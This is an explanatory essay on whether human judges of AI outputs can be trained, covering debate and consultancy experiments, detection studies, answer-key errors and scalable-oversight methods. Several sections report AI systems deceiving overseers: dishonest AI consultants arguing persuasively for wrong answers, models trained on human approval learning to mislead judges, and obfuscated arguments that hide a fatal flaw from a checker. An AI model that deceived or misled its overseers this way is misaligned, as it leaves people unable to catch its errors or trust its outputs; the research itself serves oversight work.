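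Judges' own errors also seem to have played a smaller part than at NYU. Inattention contributed to about 3% of all debate verdicts in this experiment, compared with about 6% at NYU, and false intuitions contributed to less than 1%, compared with nearly 5%. The comparison is rough because different people did the labelling. Khan and colleagues fixed the debates at three rounds partly so that judges could not stop too early.

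Their judges were underconfident in debates, whereas the NYU judges had been overconfident when their confidence was high. In non-interactive debates, the 65% of verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time. The others must have been right about 77% of the time, so the judges had some idea of which verdicts to doubt. The week of scoring may have helped. But the platform capped confidence at 95%, and people tend to be underconfident when they get most questions right, so it would be rash to credit the training.

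A judge who had learned from GPT-4 at NYU to expect a dishonest AI to give itself away would have been badly prepared for the consultants that Khan and colleagues tested a few months later. The researchers had the newer GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Dishonest consultants were now the harder ones for human judges. In tests with AI judges, choosing from more versions helped consultants more when they were arguing for the wrong answer. The researchers suspected that the models' usual training had made them good at defending the truth and poor at defending falsehoods, so trying several versions would improve their deceptive arguments more.

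The judges in these experiments had no reason to favour either answer at the start, but people who judge claims about health or politics usually do. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) therefore selected 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views, from 650 candidates on the recruitment site Prolific. The judges decided whether factual claims about the disease were true, first on their own and then after three rounds with two AI debaters or one AI consultant, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The judges could question the AI systems, which had sources to cite.

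Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference came from the mainstream group, whose accuracy rose by about seven points with debate and fell by about seven with consultancy. The sceptical group improved with both, and the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance. When judges started out right and a single consultant argued against them, only 49% were still right at the end.

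The accuracy figures are not comparable with the 84% and 88% from the story questions, because the claims were different and the judges could use what they already knew or believed. A judge with no opinion about Pashkov can follow the evidence, but one with a firm opinion about masks also has to notice when a true claim sounds like something the other side would say. Feedback on answers to questions about science-fiction stories gives judges no practice in doing this.

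The judges were again overconfident, especially when they gave probabilities above 80%. Rahman and colleagues measured this with a version of the Brier score, where lower is better. After debates, the judges scored 0.231, slightly worse than the 0.21 they would have got by saying 70% every time. After consultancies, they scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

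## Do trained judges spot errors and deception better than untrained ones?

Every judge in the NYU debates got feedback, so evidence that training works has to come from experiments that also tested untrained people. Researchers have run such experiments on detecting unsafe model reasoning, machine-written text, AI-generated faces, lies and faulty manuscripts. Trained people are usually more accurate, but mostly by ten percentage points or less, and part of the gain often comes from people becoming more suspicious of everything.

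### Predicting an unsafe answer

The experiment closest to real oversight of AI is also the smallest. Some language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer could in principle read it and stop a dangerous answer. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and asked annotators to predict from the reasoning whether the final answer would be safe or unsafe. A safe answer either refused the request or gave the user nothing useful. The task is hard because a model may write that the request is illegal and that it shouldn't help, and then help anyway.

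The annotators were seven computer-science graduate students who worked with language models. One group could study 100 examples with the correct labels, while the other had only the instructions. Everyone then judged the same 60 cases.

| | With labelled examples | Without |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 0.76 ± 0.08 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' κ) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

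The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of answers the annotator called safe that really were safe, with recall *R*, the share of all the safe answers that the annotator found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Accuracy alone would overstate the annotators' skill. Up to 75% of the answers in the study's data were unsafe, so someone who labeled every answer "unsafe" could be right about 75% of the time and still have an F1 score of zero.

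The group with examples did slightly worse on both measures. Chan and colleagues suggest that these annotators focused on irrelevant features, such as the length of the reasoning. That may be so, but seven people are too few to show it. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 18 points of accuracy to a gain of about 14. The researchers would have needed roughly 35 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of five points. They also don't report dividing the annotators at random.

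The group with examples didn't get much training either. Its members could read the labels, but didn't practise and find out whether they were right. One found the examples "intuitive enough" and never went back to them. Another spent over an hour on them without arriving at a consistent strategy, and one annotator estimated that studying all 100 properly would take at least 12 hours. So the experiment provides little evidence about what a serious course would achieve, but it does show that people given labelled examples may not learn anything from them.

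### Machine-written text, in 2021 and 2025

In much larger experiments, people have tried to tell machine-written text from human writing. The researchers know where every passage came from, so they can score every answer accurately, although this task differs from judging whether a text is correct.

When GPT-3 was still new, Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, had 780 people on Mechanical Turk read five short passages each, from stories, news articles or recipes. They identified the source 57.9% of the time when the machine was the older GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. Another 1,170 people then judged the GPT-3 material after one of three short lessons:

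- Written advice to watch for repetition and factual mistakes, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Accuracy was 52%.
- Three practice passages, with the right answer and an explanation after each guess. Accuracy was 55%.
- The same three passages, each next to one from the opposite source, again with answers and explanations. Accuracy was 53%.

Only the plain practice passages significantly improved accuracy, and only when Clark and colleagues combined the results for all three types of text. Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Untrained people chose "definitely" human or "definitely" machine about 50% of the time, compared with about 65% for those who had seen the practice passages.

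Much of the change was a greater tendency to call any text machine-written. The paper's averages imply that the practice passages raised the share of machine-written texts that people caught from 36% to 50%, but also raised the share of human texts they wrongly called machine-written from about 35% to 39%. Catches rose more than false alarms, so people did get slightly better at telling the two apart. Whether that improvement is useful depends on how common machine text is. If only one passage in ten came from a machine, the trained people would be right about 60% of the time and the untrained ones about 62%.

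Later researchers avoided this problem by showing people two texts at once, one by a human and one by a machine, so judges gained nothing by becoming more suspicious. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, used such pairs to test the effect of feedback on correctness alone. They took passages from a broad collection of Czech writing, had GPT-4o continue each one in the same style, and paired about 100 words of its continuation with about 100 words of the real one. Each of 254 Czech speakers, most of them with university degrees, judged 17 pairs. About half, chosen at random, learned after each pair whether they had been right and which text was which, but were not told what to look for.

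The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. Signal-detection sensitivity was about 0.55 with feedback and about 0.2 without it. Only the group with feedback improved during the session, and its odds of a right answer grew by about 5% with each trial. Steady growth at that rate would take a typical participant from around 55% on the first pair to nearly 75% on the last. The actual curve was very uneven, and Milička and colleagues warn that an apparent jump after the first trial may be noise.

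Feedback also weakened people's mistaken assumptions about AI text. Those without feedback expected it to be stiff and formal, and did well only on pairs where it was. They also took ease of reading as a sign of a human author. Their odds of a right answer were about eight times higher when they found the human text easier to read than the AI text. With feedback, the ratio was about three and a half, so people still relied on readability, but less. A few people without feedback were wrong nearly every time, presumably because they consistently applied a rule that led to the wrong answer. No one who received feedback kept doing this.

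Wrong beliefs also affected confidence. Participants rated their confidence from one to seven, and those without feedback were right less than half the time when they chose seven. With feedback, high confidence went with high accuracy, and participants seem to have based their confidence on better reasons. The two groups were equally confident on average, so feedback didn't just lower everyone's ratings, as calibration training often does.

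The result is encouraging for feedback without explanations, but the experiment was narrow. All the machine text came from one version of one model, which continued existing passages under a single instruction. Participants kept getting feedback to the end, so the experiment didn't test how they would do later without it. Milička and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment with job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb hosts' descriptions, in which people who got immediate feedback did not improve, though its report gives few details about the feedback.

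### Faces that look more real than real ones

Untrained people can do worse than chance at spotting AI-generated faces. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary people and "super-recognisers", who score far above average on face-recognition tests. Ordinary people caught only 31% of the fake faces, which were made with the image generator StyleGAN3, and tended to judge them as more real than photographs of real faces. One proposed explanation is that generated faces are closer to an average face and so look familiar.

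The training took about five minutes. Participants saw fake faces with obvious flaws, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, with a caption pointing out each flaw. They then judged ten faces, learning after each whether they were right, and looked at the flawed examples again.

The false-alarm rates in the table are approximate because they are calculated from published averages. The text figures are for the practice passages that Clark and colleagues used.

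| | Fakes caught | Genuine items called fake | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 texts, general public | 36% → 50% | 35% → 39% | 0.0 → 0.3 |
| AI faces, ordinary people | 31% → 51% | 46% → 51% | −0.5 → −0.1 |
| AI faces, super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 37% → 36% | 0.0 → 0.7 |

In the first column, training appears to have worked about equally well for both groups of face judges, but only the super-recognisers became better at telling fakes from photographs. They caught many more fakes and called no more real faces fake. The trained ordinary people called half of the fakes and half of the photographs fake, which is no better than chance, so training had only corrected an earlier mistake.

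Gray and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of faces, one real and one fake, so that participants couldn't score better just by being more suspicious of every face. Training now raised ordinary people's accuracy from 42% to 48% and super-recognisers' from 54% to 64%. Untrained super-recognisers scored 12 points higher than untrained ordinary people, about twice the gain ordinary people got from training.

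Two features of the design make the training effect less certain. The trained and untrained participants were recruited separately, not randomly assigned. The study also had no untrained group that was told to slow down, and that instruction might have produced some of the same gain. Ordinary people took about 3.0 seconds over a single face after training, compared with 1.6 seconds without it, and among the trained ones, those who took longer were more accurate.

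Other experiments with faces have had similarly modest results. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 184 people to a short training session or none, and the trained group scored 2.79 points higher than the control group. Trained people got better at spotting fakes but worse at recognising real faces, so some of the improvement again came from greater suspicion. Gray and colleagues summarise two earlier experiments. In one, advice about flaws combined with feedback after every trial improved people's judgments by about 10%. In the other, three kinds of training each brought accuracy to around 60%, compared with 51% in the control group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

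### Lies

Psychologists have been trying to train people to detect lies for much longer. People are normally only slightly better than chance at telling lies from true statements, so there is plenty of room to improve. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 63% of untrained people. This is a real improvement, but too small to make anyone reliable at detecting lies.

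In the eleven studies that allowed lies and true statements to be analyzed separately, accuracy rose by 0.42 standard deviations on lies but only 0.06 on true statements. If trainees had only become more suspicious, they would have done worse on true statements. Suppose untrained people catch 50% of lies and accept 60% of true statements. If they only lower their threshold for calling a statement a lie until they catch 60% of lies, they'll accept just 50% of true statements. The pattern Hauch and colleagues found is more like 60% on both. So the trainees probably became both more suspicious and somewhat better at telling lies from true statements, and the two effects roughly cancelled out on true statements.

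Teaching people signs of truth instead of signs of lying improved only their accuracy on true statements. Judges who are taught only the signs of a wrong answer will therefore probably improve mainly on wrong answers, so it may help to teach them a few signs of a right answer too.

Lessons about what liars say had larger effects than lessons about gestures, facial expressions or tone of voice. Training by feedback also had only small effects. This is compatible with the Czech experiment, in which one machine wrote every fake. Liars and their stories differ, so a rule learned from one liar may not help judges spot the next.

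### Planted errors in manuscripts

Finding errors in a scientific paper is much closer to judging AI outputs. In 2004, Schroter and colleagues published a randomised trial of training for reviewers at the British Medical Journal, who had to find errors planted in manuscripts. Some reviewers attended a workshop and others taught themselves from an electronic package. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, a later synthesis of such research, the package significantly improved the quality of reviews and the workshop did not. Reviewers who had used the package identified more errors and recommended rejection more often, but the improvement didn't seem to last.

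A higher rejection rate is weak evidence of better judgement when every manuscript contains errors. Finding more of the planted errors is better evidence, because a reviewer has to name a particular mistake to get credit for it. But a reviewer who makes twice as many complaints will probably identify a few more planted errors even without better judgement, so researchers also need to count the unfounded complaints. Organisers who plant errors in AI outputs should also include some clean outputs and record what judges object to in them.

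Other attempts to train reviewers have been disappointing. After brief, general training failed to improve reviews, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* had new reviewers discuss their first three manuscripts with an experienced reviewer (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012, *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*). *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined studies of this kind of mentoring with the BMJ trial and with experiments in which editors sent reviewers ratings of their reviews. Across four randomised trials and 616 reviewers, training had no effect on the quality of reports.

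Some of the training may have worked despite the overall result. The four trials' results varied widely, all four were at high risk of bias because of dropouts, and the meta-analysis combined the BMJ's workshop and its self-taught package into one group. Rating a report's overall quality is also different from counting the errors found. Still, a few hours of training have not reliably made reviewers, who are educated and know their field, better at a job they already do.

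### Cues, delays and wrong beliefs

Training helped Czech readers and super-recognisers but did little or nothing for the graduate students and most of the peer reviewers. The difference might depend on whether there was a stable cue to find, whether people got immediate feedback, or whether they held a mistaken belief that someone could correct.

Whether training helps is best explained by whether the material contains a cue that judges can learn to spot. In the experiment on unsafe answers, Chan and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier that uses the numbers inside the model instead of the words it writes. Trained on the same 100 examples, the probe beat both groups of annotators. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was given the examples as text, did not match the probe. The model's internal state therefore contained a usable signal, but its written reasoning apparently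 contained much less of one, so there may have been hardly any pattern for the annotators to find. Similarly, Gray and colleagues note that attempts to train people to spot morphed photographs, which blend two faces so that two people can share a passport, succeeded only when the blending had left obvious flaws.

People also have to be able to see the cue. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* cites studies in which stylometry, the statistical analysis of writing style, separated AI from human text almost perfectly in English and Japanese. Yet Japanese readers had trouble with the same task in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*. The Czech readers must have found a cue they could see, though Milička and colleagues couldn't say exactly what.

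Psychologists have long argued over whether people fail to detect lies because they rely on the wrong cues or because there are few good ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations, starting with 66 behaviours that people might take as signs of lying. It found that people strongly associated lying with seeming incompetent. If wrong cues are the main problem, training should help a great deal, since a trainer can name better ones. The studies that Hauch and colleagues combined found modest gains from training, which suggests that a shortage of good cues is at least part of the problem.

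Prompt feedback has less support as an explanation. The Czech participants improved with it, but the people who judged dating profiles and job applications didn't, and feedback had only small effects on detecting lies. It also wasn't necessary, because the BMJ's reviewers improved for a while with a package they worked through on their own. Prompt feedback probably matters most when nobody explains anything, since learners then have to connect each mark to the text themselves, while they still remember it. None of these experiments varied only the delay, so this is partly a guess.

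Correcting a mistaken belief can bring a quick gain, since three examples can be enough to show people that a machine writes good sentences. In the GPT-3 experiment, practice passages helped most with stories, by nearly nine points, compared with two for news articles, perhaps because many people assumed that machines couldn't be creative. After the practice, people also gave fewer reasons based on what they thought machines could do, and twice as large a share of their reasons concerned the content of the text.

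But a person whose only rule points the wrong way will score below 50% on pairs, and unlearning that rule will only bring them up to 50%. To go further, they need a rule that points the right way. The ordinary people in the face experiment went from 42% to 48%, so they may only have lost a false impression. The Czech readers ended at 65%, so they must have had a valid cue, but they may have known it before the experiment. For example, a reader might get 65% right on half of the pairs by using a good rule and 45% on the other half by using a bad one, for an average of 55%. If feedback persuades the reader to use the good rule every time, accuracy rises to 65% without the reader learning a new rule.

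A short round of practice with known answers is therefore worth trying for judges of AI outputs who are likely to start with wrong ideas about how AI fails. It takes minutes and may remove their worst mistakes. Organisers should test the judges with pairs afterwards, so that suspicion isn't mistaken for skill, and test them again whenever the AI changes. In earlier research, super-recognisers could spot StyleGAN2 faces without training, but with StyleGAN3 faces they did no better than chance until Gray and colleagues showed them the new generator's flaws.

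## What happens when the question exceeds the judge's knowledge?

Anyone can look at a face and guess whether a computer made it, but judging whether an AI system has worked out a chemical reaction correctly takes knowledge that most people don't have. A judge may lack a fact that decides the case, such as the colour of a compound. Another may have all the facts but be unable to follow the reasoning that connects them. A third may be able to check everything, but would need a week and has only ten minutes.

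Feedback on correctness can teach a judge who lacked a fact the answer to that question, but this helps only if the same fact comes up again. A judge who can't follow the reasoning would have to work out a whole method from a long series of right-or-wrong marks, which is why people learn organic chemistry from teachers and textbooks. A judge who is short of time can learn which checks to make first, but still won't have time for the rest. In all three cases, judges can also learn how often they get such questions wrong, which is useful if they are allowed to decline them.

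### Half an hour with a search engine

In late 2023, researchers at New York University released GPQA to create a wide, measurable expertise gap. It contains 448 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people with relevant PhD-level training. Other experts in the same field then tried the questions, as did skilled people from other fields, such as a physicist given a chemistry question. The non-experts had full web access and spent an average of more than 30 minutes per question. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they got 34% right, where guessing would give 25%. The experts got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they identified afterwards.

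If the non-experts had found the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest, they would have scored 34%. So half an hour of searching helped them very little. One reason may be that the missing knowledge isn't always written down where an outsider would look. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman showed a question about a reaction with a bright yellow product. He guessed that many papers on such compounds never mention their colour, and noted that the questions that worked best needed this kind of practical knowledge as well as difficult concepts.

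The non-experts had to answer the questions themselves, whereas a judge of AI outputs usually has an answer and an explanation to examine. The judge's task may be easier, but only if the judge can tell a good explanation from a bad one.

AI systems now do far better on these questions than the non-experts did. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the expert validators got right and most non-experts got wrong, GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark appeared. By 1 September 2026, the best result in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because scores had levelled off near the top. (The experts' 65% comes from the full set, so it isn't a fair comparison.)

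Suppose a model got 95% right on questions where a non-expert gets 34%. When the two disagreed and one was right, the model would be the right one at least 92% of the time. A judge who rejected every answer that differed from their own would mostly reject correct answers.

High scores also leave judges few errors to practise on. The best model got only nine of the 198 Diamond questions wrong, and some of those may be mistakes in the answer key. To give judges more errors, organisers would have to plant them or use an older model's answers.

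### Three minutes for a long story

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge when they have the facts but too little time to go through them. For reading questions, 35 people recruited on the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. They had the model's answer, its argument, and the whole passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long (somewhat under 4,000 words). They could read perhaps a fifth of it in that time at an ordinary speed. For programming questions, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

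The people judged outputs from each model before and after the model was trained on human approval. Wen and colleagues trained the reading model against two reward models, one that imitated earlier judges of the same kind of question and one built from general preferences for chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot, the students had also mostly relied on a few simple tests.

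| | Reading, judges of the same task | Reading, general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts overall, before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts overall, after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

The first two rows cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty doesn't explain the increase. The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, so a developer who looked only at the ratings would have seen progress. In one of the reading conditions, people judged the trained model's outputs less accurately than chance.

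The judges' mistakes weren't due to a lack of effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the models were trained than before. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

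The experiment used small models from 2023 and 2024 and very short time limits, so its figures are weak evidence of how often a careful reviewer would miss an error by a current system. It also did not vary the judges' ability. But people without a time limit had established the right answers to the reading questions, so humans could obtain the knowledge needed. Feedback might have taught the judges to search the passage for counter-evidence before reading the model's argument, but they still could not have read 4,000 words in three minutes.

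Experts run out of time as well. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes mathematicians who met at Harvard for two days to grade proofs by AI systems. Peer review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, although the paper spends much of that time waiting. Mathematicians can avoid some of this work by having proofs written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement matches the intended problem. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes 68 problems stated in Lean. AI wrote 18 of the statements, and Epoch AI warned that errors might remain because its staff are not Lean experts.

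### A flaw that neither side can find

Even a judge with unlimited patience may be unable to reach a reliable conclusion by following an argument. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had people debate physics questions before human judges, and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step is wrong, so the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

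A debater can build a case for a wrong answer without any special insight. They pick a plausible sub-claim that would support their answer and has about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong. They then support that sub-claim with another chosen the same way. After many repetitions, they will have enough false but plausible claims to defend the wrong answer easily.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, an enormous number from cryptography, to illustrate the problem. The honest debater says it can be broken into prime factors and cites a standard test that shows this without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it, so there are no factors at all. One of those two steps must be false, but anyone who could say which, for any X, could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times. Nobody knows how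 to factor RSA-2048, so the honest debater can't identify the false step. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge can learn that factoring is hard and that the failure to find a mistake therefore proves nothing, but they saw no similar clue in their physics debates.

The judge has to tell these obfuscated arguments from long, honest ones. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. The dishonest side can also attack an honest argument by insisting that it probably contains a mistake somewhere.

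Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If half the arguments she sees are obfuscated in this way, the rest are sound, and she accepts any argument in which she finds no error, she will be right 51% of the time. Telling her after each debate whether she was right won't help, because being more or less willing to accept arguments can't make up for being unable to tell the sound ones from the flawed ones. Explanatory feedback helps with many other mistakes but not with this one, because an organiser with an answer key can say that the conclusion was wrong but would have to find the false step to explain why.

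Barnes and Christiano also noticed that a long argument often requires near-certainty about each part. In their examples, the honest side often won on a particular step only if the judge was at least 99% sure of it, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. If 100 steps each have an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. The judges at NYU were wrong far more than 1% of the time when they felt nearly certain.

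Experts don't usually arrive at their beliefs through such chains. A physicist may be right to be 90% sure of an answer because it resembles many problems they have solved. To persuade a layperson, the physicist would have to replace that experience with explicit steps, and the result may be so long that the physicist couldn't find a mistake in it either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later theoretical post, similarly argues that even if an AI system can check a computation in a short form, the version a human could judge may be too long to write out.

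The main theoretical reply is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). In the older kind of debate, one side breaks its claim into smaller ones and the other has to say which is false. In the new version, the second side, called the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true. Suppose one step in a 100-step argument is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true, which implies one expected mistake, enough to undermine the conclusion. The dishonest side can win only by showing that a particular estimate is off, but it doesn't know where the flaw is either. An honest side that understands its argument can show that particular steps deserve more than 99%.

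This removes the dishonest side's main advantage, but the proof applies only to stable arguments, where small errors in the estimates don't overturn the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano had already made an exception for arguments so robust that they hold unless they contain many flaws. It isn't clear how many important questions have arguments of that kind. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, and doesn't show that human judges could settle the small questions at the end accurately enough. Bowman conceded a harder limit for his own plan, saying "we're stuck" if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge.

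### When the answer key is wrong

Organisers who want to train judges on hard questions need other people to answer those questions first, and those people make mistakes. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a revision published on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the 350 and removing 12.

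Tests can serve as the answer key for code, but someone has to write them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Three experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI included it. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers each re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose problems the model struggled with, but those 82 alone are 16% of the 500. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

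OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Engineers trained on which flaws to look for marked 249 tasks as broken. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. The two reviews differed most over tests that were too lenient. The engineers picked these as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the other review.

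Finding the questions is difficult too. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test covering 285 graduate subjects, first used crowd workers to find sources. Experts found most of the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and the project lost much of its early funding. Even some of the experts relied on exercise websites whose answers turned out to be wrong.

If 10% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90% and is wrongly corrected on the other 10%. The table gives the same calculation for weaker judges, assuming that questions have two choices and that errors in the key are independent of the judges' errors.

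| Judge's true accuracy | Score against the key | "Wrong" marks that are themselves mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 31% |
| 70% | 66% | 21% |

The more accurate a judge is, the less they should trust being marked wrong. A weak judge can still learn from this answer key, since about four in five of the corrections they receive are valid. For a judge who is right 90% of the time, only half are valid, and accepting them all may lead the judge to give up good habits. Even a perfect judge might fail an entry test marked with this key.

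The answer key's errors may also be correlated with the judges' errors. A judge who shares the misconceptions of the experts who wrote the key could score 100% and be chosen over a judge who is always right.

Organisers can catch some errors by asking experts to redo the questions without seeing the answer key. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as law and banking, experts carried out 96 tasks from scratch that they hadn't previously worked on, which took around 130 hours in total. They found minor problems in 10% of these tasks, in the instructions, marking scheme or other details. Rechecking only the questions that the best judges fail takes less time, but it will mostly turn up keys that penalise right answers. It will miss keys that reward a mistake everyone makes, because nobody fails those questions.

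### Rating outside one's field

A rater who doesn't understand an answer can pass it to someone who does. In December 2024, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a TechCrunch report, Google told contractors at GlobalLogic to stop doing this. Earlier guidelines had told raters to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. The new ones told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't, even when the prompt needed specialist knowledge. They could now skip only prompts with a lot of missing information or with harmful content that required special consent. One contractor objected that they had thought skipping was meant to give the task to someone better.

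Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. Feedback on style can be useful, since a person who knows no cardiology can still tell that an answer about heart disease is badly organised. It does little harm if the company keeps style ratings separate from accuracy ratings, but if the company combines them into one score, a fluent wrong answer can get a good mark from someone who never claimed to know whether it was right. The report doesn't say which Google did.

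Specialists can also help answer questions that none of them could answer alone. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) start from the fact that a cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's illness but can often say that it isn't heart disease. Their questions have *K* possible answers, each belonging to one specialist's field. They send each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who says only whether the answer from their own field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option.

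The organisers then count how often the AI system avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. If *q* is that share, the estimated accuracy of the system is:

$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a system that guesses at random will avoid the excluded one 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives an accuracy of 3 × 0.75 − 2, or 25%. A system that avoids it 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 85%.

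A "no" excludes only one option, so it is less informative than the full answer. At 85% accuracy, organisers need about 3.4 exclusions to learn as much as from one complete answer when there are four options, and more than ten when there are ten. But exclusions are much easier to get. If organisers send 800 four-option questions to random specialists, about 200 should come back with a "yes" and 600 with a "no". Together, these are as informative as about 380 complete answers, and no specialist has to judge anything outside their field.

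The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If they exclude the right answer in 2% of the "no" cases, the system with a true accuracy of 85% will appear to have about 80%. Specialists therefore have to be calibrated about where their knowledge ends, and organisers can train them on this with known-answer questions from their own field. The method also needs a fixed list of options that divides neatly among specialists, and a patient whose heart disease has damaged their kidneys doesn't fit such a list.

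Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial questions, and also used the estimates to improve AI systems automatically. The method suits those purposes because they depend on averages over many questions, but it is much less useful to someone who has to decide about a single answer. For example, if an AI system diagnoses a heart attack and an oncologist confirms that the patient doesn't have cancer, the heart attack diagnosis still hasn't been checked.

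## Can judges be trained to use an AI assistant without deferring to it?

When judges lack the knowledge to check an answer, the usual remedy is to give them an AI assistant. It can look up a legal term, explain a step in a calculation or find the relevant page of a long document within seconds, whereas there are too few experts to sit beside every judge. (Debate is one form of such help.)

A judge working alone has to learn to tell right outputs from wrong ones, but a judge with an assistant mainly has to learn to notice when the assistant is wrong, often on a subject where the assistant has more knowledge than the judge. Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's answer or advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right.

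Two biases make over-reliance more likely. Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions in its rules on human oversight, is the tendency to assume a machine's answer is correct and to overlook evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. A judge who expects the assistant to be right may treat every source they find as support for its answer.

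### Answer if you know, defer if you don't

An early experiment was encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who answered difficult questions while chatting with a language model did better than the model alone and better than people without it. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, the collection of story questions that the NYU debates also used. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, which Bowman and colleagues thought had helped.

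In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) went back to the transcripts and found that, on the MMLU questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy in the original experiment was highest when people sent no messages at all. If cross-examination had produced most of the gain, one might expect people who sent more messages to be more accurate.

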